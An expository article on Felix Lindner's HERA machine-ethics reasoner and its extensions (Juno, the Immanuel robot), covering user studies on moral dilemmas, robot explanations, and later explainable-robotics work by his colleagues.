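Polynomial time means that the computation grows moderately with the length of the plan. For a co-NP-complete problem, a violation is easy to confirm given the right subset of the plan's steps, but finding that subset may require trying them all. The PSPACE-complete checks are as hard as planning itself, because the program has to consider plans that the robot never proposed. These are worst-case results, and a five-step plan has only 32 subsets to try.

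Most of the principles depend on the plan's final state, so do-no-harm allows a robot to injure someone if the injury has healed by the end of the plan. A modeller who objects to this can add a fact that becomes true when the injury occurs and stays true forever.

### Who writes the model?

Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, praised HERA as more ethically flexible than other attempts at machine ethics, but objected that humans have to build the causal models it uses to judge situations and that the robot cannot change them in response to new information or a new environment.

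Lindner and colleagues had pointed out the same limitation in 2017 and offered a partial remedy. The robot keeps several models instead of one, each with a probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule as it watches people praise or punish things. They demonstrated this with "Cake or Death", a thought experiment by Stuart Armstrong in which a robot does not know whether it should bake people a cake or kill them. A cake is worth either +1 or −1 and three deaths are worth either +3 or −3, which gives four models, each with a starting probability of 25 percent. The robot assumes that people praise a good thing with a probability of 0.8 and a thing that is not good with a probability of 0.2, and that these probabilities are reversed for punishment.

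After the robot sees someone praise a cake, the two models in which cakes are good rise to a probability of 40 percent each. After it sees someone punish a killing, the correct model, in which cakes are good and deaths are bad, reaches 64 percent. By utilitarian standards, the robot is now 80 percent confident that baking is permissible and 20 percent confident that killing is. By the Pareto principle, its confidence that killing is permissible is higher, at 36 percent. The praise alone did not help the utilitarian robot choose, because three deaths outweigh one cake whether deaths are good or bad, and so its choice depends only on which they are.

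Nallur's objection is therefore too strong about values, which the robot can learn, but it still holds for the causal equations. For example, the robot may discover that Mr Smith values his health, but not that lies motivate him. Lindner and colleagues left learning about causes and intentions to future work.

### From HERA to Juno

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists in Manchester who work on proving that autonomous systems behave as intended, extended HERA with Lindner and Bentzen. *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues, 2021) presents Juno, a program that embeds HERA in an agent that perceives its surroundings and acts. Juno adapts a default model to the context. At night, for example, being able to see loses its value and being awake becomes bad for the residents. HERA then determines which actions are permissible, and Juno selects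 one of them. Modelling becomes a little easier because people can write down the exceptions separately. Juno also derives each action's goals from general goals for the whole system, since users found it difficult to specify them one by one.

The test case was a smart home that could switch on the lights or a games console, or evacuate the house. When the children were noisy, the utilitarian version switched on the console whether a parent wanted to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian version did so only when the parent wanted to wrap presents, because the children would benefit from those. But the Kantian principle only rules actions out, so on a quiet evening it gave no reason to prefer turning on the lights to evacuating the house. Dennis and colleagues therefore used the utilitarian principle to choose among the permissible actions.

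They also proved a safety property of both versions by model checking, in which a program examines every possible sequence of contexts:

- □(B(fire) → ◇D(evacuate))

In words, whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually evacuates the house.

HERA's equations are deterministic, so the lie to Mr Smith always works. The probabilities in the cake example are about what people value, and the outcome of each action is still certain. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) addressed uncertain outcomes with a procedure by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. For each possible outcome of an action, the program checks whether the decision would be defensible in hindsight, given what the agent knew at the time. They noted that HERA lets people compare different theories' recommendations but does not combine them. Their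 procedure can weigh arguments from several theories together, and they suggested that HERA could supply some of the judgments.

The most instructive failure came from a Juno smart home that used double effect. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a fire after dark, when people can see to leave only if the lights are on. Safety has a utility of +10 and the lights −1, because they use electricity. The home did not evacuate people because the lights were a bad means to safety, and double effect forbids bad means, however small the harm. In the simplified model that Dennis and Fisher print, evacuation also breaks the rule against intending anything bad, since the model lists the lights being on as an intended consequence.

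Dennis and Fisher used the case to argue that an ethical system is not correct just because the people concerned approve of it, since many of them would have approved this model. The four creators of Juno could not agree on a solution. By 2024 Dennis and Fisher were inclined to treat electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. Even if the lights somehow used no electricity, people could still see, so the electricity use would become a side effect, which is allowed.

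The same change would make the care robot's lie permissible under the principle of double effect. If a modeller gives Mr Smith's false belief a utility of 0 and moves the −1 to a further consequence, the insult to his dignity, then the belief that produces his health is no longer bad. The insult is only a side effect, because it causes nothing further. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Almost any harmful means can become a side effect if someone describes the harm as something slightly separate. HERA has no rule for where to assign values in a causal chain, so the verdict depends on the modeller's choice.

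## Robots that explain their decisions to people

Mr Smith's daughter cannot tell which part of the model somebody assigned a value of −1 if she hears only that HERA permits the care robot's lie. If the robot adds that the insult to her father's dignity is a mere side effect, she can object that this is an odd way to describe deceiving him.

On his page at Ulm University, Lindner listed his aim of right decisions for the right reasons under "Explainability of AI Systems" and machine ethics as a separate interest. The two belong together because people can only check a robot's reasons if it can state them. HERA gave his robots moral reasons, and from 2017 on he also worked on how the robots could tell people about those reasons.

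### Immanuel

Lindner's main robot for this work was a 3D-printed head called Immanuel. The name refers to Kant and is an acronym of "Interactive Moral Machine bAsed oN mUltiple Ethical principLes". The hardware came from InMoov, an open-source design for a humanoid robot. Immanuel could move its head and eyes up, down, left and right, and its jaw up and down.

In 2017, Lindner and colleagues described how Immanuel produces a spoken answer to a dilemma. HERA checks an action in a causal agency model against an ethical principle. It records the verdict and which of the principle's conditions the action meets or violates. The robot then picks a matching sentence pattern and sequence of movements from a database. When asked about the lie to Mr Smith under the principle of double effect, Immanuel says that lying is not allowed because it would use a bad means. A speech program turns the text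 into sound and provides the timing of each speech sound, which the robot uses to time its jaw movements.

The reason in the sentence comes from HERA's calculation. The movements are meant to make the robot look as if it is thinking, and the calculation doesn't need them.

### Experiments on moral dilemmas

In *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot*, Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen (2017) had people talk to Immanuel about whether the lie to Mr Smith is permissible. The robot first signalled that it was unsure, then disagreed with whatever view the participant took, and finally asked for a justification. HERA suits this role because its principles lead to different verdicts on the lie, so the robot can argue for either side.

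At first, participants who tended towards utilitarian judgments were more certain of their view than those who tended towards deontology, which judges some actions as wrong in themselves. This difference had disappeared by the end of the conversation. Both groups included people who argued for lying and people who argued against it. Since Immanuel took everyone through the same steps, the change could have come from the robot's disagreement, from having to justify a view aloud or from more time to think. Because Immanuel contradicted everyone, it was more of a sparring partner than a robot explaining its own reasons. Lindner and colleagues suggested that some people could use it to become aware of their own moral standpoints.

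HERA's principles may also predict which dilemmas people find hard. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) expected a dilemma to feel harder when the utilitarian and Pareto principles give different verdicts. The verdicts differ for the trolley dilemma but match for the sinking boat, where the big man dies either way. A third story, about a pregnant woman, has the same structure as the trolley dilemma. If the doctors treat her, she dies and her triplets live, and if they don't, she lives and the triplets die.

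Sixty people on the online platform Mechanical Turk saw the stories in pairs and chose the harder decision in each.

| Pair | Votes for the first as harder | Votes for the second as harder |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy / trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy / boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley / boat | 44 | 16 |

The pattern fits the prediction, and the result for the trolley and the boat is clear. Kuhnert and colleagues also report the difference between the pregnancy and the boat as significant at the 5 percent level, but an exact two-sided test on 38 against 22 gives p = 0.052. The boat was the only dilemma of the supposedly easier type, so it may have seemed easier for some other reason. The instructions also told participants to aim at saving lives, which settles part of the moral question in advance. Kuhnert and colleagues asked for a replication with more people.

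The next experiments were about how people judge the robot. Psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues had found in 2016 that people blame a mechanical-looking robot more for failing to sacrifice one person to save several than for doing so, but blame a human more for making the sacrifice. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz later found parallel judgments in the United States and Japan. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (2018), Wächter and Lindner compared blame across several dilemmas instead of one. The choice of dilemma matters a great deal. In the Freiburg group's earlier work, people were very unsure about a runaway coal train and about the lie to Mr Smith, but not about a robot babysitter whose ten-year-old charge wants to watch a film the parent has forbidden. Most thought the robot should obey the parent.

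Lindner argued for giving a robot several ethical theories partly because it could then signal uncertainty when they conflict. In the pilot study *Perception of an Uncertain Ethical Reasoning Robot* (2018), Stellmach and Lindner found a possible drawback to signalling uncertainty. They recruited 80 German speakers through social media and showed them one of two versions of a video in which the robot Immanuel considers whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley and save five people. In both versions, the robot says it would push him. In the version shown to 45 participants, it says so plainly. In the version shown to the other 35, it speaks more slowly, says "hm", "I think" and "probably", moves its eyes and head a lot, and looks at the viewer less.

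Participants rated the robot's blame on a five-point scale. The median was 4 for both versions, and the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.052). Similar shares of participants thought pushing was wrong: 73 percent for the certain robot and 77 percent for the uncertain one. Ratings of the robot's warmth, competence and morality hardly differed.

Stellmach and Lindner then excluded everyone who had heard of trolley problems before, reasoning that these people had already made up their minds and did not listen closely. Among the remaining 53, the median blame was 5 for the uncertain robot and 3.5 for the certain one (p = 0.029). This is weak evidence, because they chose the subgroup after the main test had failed. A second experiment, reported in a journal article (Stellmach and Lindner, 2019), suggested that people unfamiliar with the dilemma blame the uncertain robot more because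 it seems more humanlike. In the pilot study, they had offered another explanation, that a robot that hesitates seems to have thought about the act and done it anyway. Neither version of Immanuel asked a human what to do, although that was the original reason for signalling uncertainty.

A robot can also reject the choice it has been given. In conversations with Immanuel, one participant hoped that somebody could warn the miner on the side track. Lindner, Kuhnert and colleagues turned such answers into a procedure in *Perception of Creative Responses to Moral Dilemmas by a Conversational Robot* (2019). If an ethical principle forbids every available plan, a fatalistic robot replies that nothing anyone does makes a difference. A creative robot changes the description of the situation until a permissible plan exists, for instance by delaying an event or adding an action. It could motivate Mr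 Smith without lying by reminding him how great life with his grandchildren is.

Lindner and colleagues showed 200 people on the recruitment platform Prolific one dilemma each, followed by videos of Immanuel giving four different answers. The participants chose the solution they preferred:

| Dilemma | Fatalistic | Utilitarian | Deontological | Creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal train | 9 | 12 | 4 | 39 |
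| Lie to Mr Smith | 3 | 4 | 9 | 57 |
| Forbidden film | 2 | 11 | 31 | 19 |

The creative answer won where people had been unsure, but not where they had a clear opinion. Even for the film, though, more participants (27 of 63) found the creative robot the most appealing than any other robot. Unsurprisingly, people like an answer in which nobody has to die or lie. Finding one that would work in reality is harder, and the procedure did not do this by itself. Someone still had to model the creative alternative by hand, including the assumption that talking about the grandchildren will motivate Mr Smith.

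In both video experiments, Immanuel followed a script for its words and gestures. The results are useful for designing a robot's manner, but they do not show whether people understand a robot better when it gives them the reasons HERA has calculated.

### Extracting reasons from a verdict

Until 2019 HERA had no satisfactory general method for calculating such reasons. Katrin Möllney worked on the problem in her Freiburg bachelor thesis, *Berechnung von Gründen unter verschiedenen ethischen Prinzipien* (2019) ("Calculating reasons under various ethical principles"), which Lindner supervised. *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, which the two published the same year, presents a method that starts from the formula HERA used to reach its verdict, so nobody has to write the explanations separately and the robot cannot give a reason that played no part in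 the judgment.

In their example, a trolley is heading for person 1, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it towards person 2. The do-no-harm principle forbids pulling the lever. The program finds two kinds of reason for this verdict:

- A sufficient reason is a smallest set of facts that settles the verdict. Here it is Bad(death of 2) ∧ Causes(pull, death of 2).
- A necessary reason is a condition without which the verdict would change. Here each of the two facts is one. If the death were not bad, or if pulling the lever did not cause it, the bystander could pull.

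The distinction between sufficient and necessary reasons matters if pulling the lever would kill two people. Either death alone is sufficient to forbid it, so neither is necessary. If the robot mentions only the first death, its explanation is true, but a bystander who gets that person off the track in time will find that pulling the lever is still forbidden. The necessary reason is that pulling the lever causes one death *or* the other, so a bystander given this reason would know to prevent both.

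In logic, the smallest sufficient sets are the prime implicants of the formula, and the necessary conditions are its prime implicates. The program can list them all, but some make strange explanations. For example, one sufficient reason why the bystander may leave the lever alone is that this does not cause the death of person 1 and that the survival of person 2 is not bad, though nobody would mention the second part. Lindner and Möllney borrowed an idea from the philosopher J. L. Mackie and looked for necessary reasons that are also part of a sufficient one. This leaves the sensible answer that refraining does not cause the death of person 1. In the case with two deaths, no reason passes this test, so the robot has to give one of the other kinds of reason.

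The method was too slow for conversation. Explaining a verdict under double effect took several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer, even for this small trolley problem, because the number of prime implicants can grow exponentially. The method also did not consider what the listener already knew. Someone who had never heard of the do-no-harm principle might ask why causing a death should count against an action, and the program could not explain this.

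Lindner and Möllney raised a deeper objection with an example from the philosopher Michael Stocker. If you visit a friend in hospital and explain that visiting causes no harm, you have correctly explained why the visit is permissible, but your friend was hoping to hear that you care. HERA's principles determine which actions are permissible, but the reason for choosing a particular permissible action must come from elsewhere, such as the robot's goals. "The right reasons" surely include that reason too.

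### Why this plan and not another?

People often ask why a robot did one thing rather than another. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a retired jewel thief gets his care robot to help with burglaries. Frank plans a heist to impress Jennifer, and his own principle permits this because impressing her has the highest utility. He might still want to ask the robot why they aren't buying her flowers instead.

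To answer such a contrastive question, the robot needs a plan that contains the flowers. The system by Krarup and colleagues turns the question into a new planning problem. Suppose a railway conductor uses it on the usual trolley problem, and it follows the do-no-harm principle and recommends leaving the lever alone. When the conductor asks why it would not pull the lever, the system goes through these steps:

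1. It looks for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies do-no-harm.
2. No such plan exists, so it drops the principle and looks for any plan that includes pulling the lever.
3. It extracts the necessary reasons for both verdicts. Refraining does not cause the five deaths, while pulling the lever causes the one.
4. It puts both plans, verdicts and reasons into a short text.

The conductor can then ask again under the utilitarian principle and learn that pulling the lever is permissible because saving five lives is better than saving one. The system builds each principle into the planning problem differently. For deontology, it deletes all actions that are bad in themselves. For do-no-harm, it tracks which bad facts the robot has produced and rejects plans that end with any of them. For utilitarianism, it tries possible final states, starting with the best, until it finds one that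 a plan can reach.

Krarup and colleagues recruited 300 people on Prolific to test the explanations. They excluded those who took less than three minutes or more than thirty, which left 245 by their count, although their reported sizes for the six groups add up to 242. Everyone read the robot's verdict on the trolley with an explanation based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Half of the groups also read about the alternative. Participants were then asked to set aside their own opinion and predict the same robot's verdict on pushing a man off a bridge to stop the trolley.

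The most informative comparison is between the deontological and utilitarian groups. Both had read that pulling the lever is permissible, but the deontological group's explanation was that pulling a lever is not inherently bad, while the utilitarian group's was that five saved lives are better than one. The utilitarian group thought it much more likely that the robot would approve of pushing the man (p < 0.0001), so people did not base their predictions on the verdict alone. This is the best evidence from any of Lindner's experiments that people learn something about a robot's future behaviour from its reasons that they cannot learn from its decisions.

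However, the deontological group's explanation left out whether pushing a man is inherently bad. The participants assumed that it is, and so did Krarup and colleagues. But if a careless modeller gave pushing a value of 0, the robot would permit it, and the participants' sensible prediction would be wrong.

Describing the alternative as well made no significant difference. In the introduction, Krarup and colleagues still call contrastive explanations more effective in some circumstances, but the two comparisons closest to significance had p-values of 0.065 and 0.07. They suggest that people may work out the contrast themselves. This is plausible for a dilemma with two options. They did not test longer plans, and the suggestion is much less plausible for one with twenty steps, because a person cannot easily guess what the alternative would have led to.

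### Explaining tasks, lessons and routes

In Ulm, Lindner also worked on explanations unrelated to moral dilemmas. Planning programs usually justify a step by a causal link, meaning the step brings about something a later step needs. For example, a robot picks up a key because it will have to unlock a door. Causal links don't answer every question about a plan, such as why the robot fetches the key before the cups when either order would work. Lindner and Conny Olz looked for a broader range of answers in *Step-by-Step Task Plan Explanations Beyond Causal Links* (2022). A year earlier, they had worked with two colleagues on planners that break large tasks, such as making breakfast, into smaller ones. They wanted to make these task descriptions easier to understand by stating what each large task requires and achieves.

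Lindner's list of interests at Ulm University also includes explanations "as input and output". As input, they come from a person teaching the robot. He and Jakob Karalus worked with TAMER, a method in which a human trainer watches a robot and rewards or criticises what it does. The robot learns to predict the trainer's approval and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most. This can take a long time because criticism alone contains little information. If a robot could have gone in four directions and the trainer criticises its choice, three possibilities remain.

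In papers of 2021 and 2022, Karalus and Lindner sped up this learning with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have had to be different. If a person says "Turning left would have been right", the robot learns the good direction at once. If the person says "Driving straight on would have been fine if nobody had been standing there", the robot learns which feature of the situation mattered and can apply the lesson in other corridors. With Amar Halilovic, they also applied two-way explanation to social navigation, where a robot could learn manners from people's explanations and explain its own behaviour in return.

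In 2022 Halilovic and Lindner used LIME to explain a robot's local path, the stretch it is about to drive. LIME is a widely used method for explaining single decisions by programs whose inner workings are hard to read. It changes the input many times, observes how the output changes and fits a simple model to the results. For a path, this can reveal which obstacle makes the robot swerve. The explanation is an approximation from the outside, so it may be mistaken, unlike a reason taken from HERA's own formula. LIME also cannot supply considerations that the path planner lacks, so if the planner does not take blocked doorways into account, LIME will not give them as a reason. In 2023 Halilovic and Lindner combined text with pictures, which can show the obstacle instead of describing where it is.

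People are particularly likely to want an explanation when something has gone wrong. In 2020 Lindner contributed to a taxonomy by Suzanne Tolmeijer and colleagues of the robot failures that affect people's trust and of strategies for dealing with them. Halilovic made failures a focus of his doctoral research in Ulm, which he continued after Lindner's death. In Robohub's *Interview with Amar Halilovic* (June 2025), he described a framework that explains a robot's actions in terms of its surroundings, especially when those actions fail. He had found that people interpret the same kind of behaviour differently depending on how urgent the situation is and whether something has failed. His more recent work therefore examined how a robot can choose when to explain itself, for how long and in what form, to suit the person and the situation. He next wanted robots to learn from users' feedback and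 adjust their explanations as they go, and he planned further user studies to test whether this helps people in practice.
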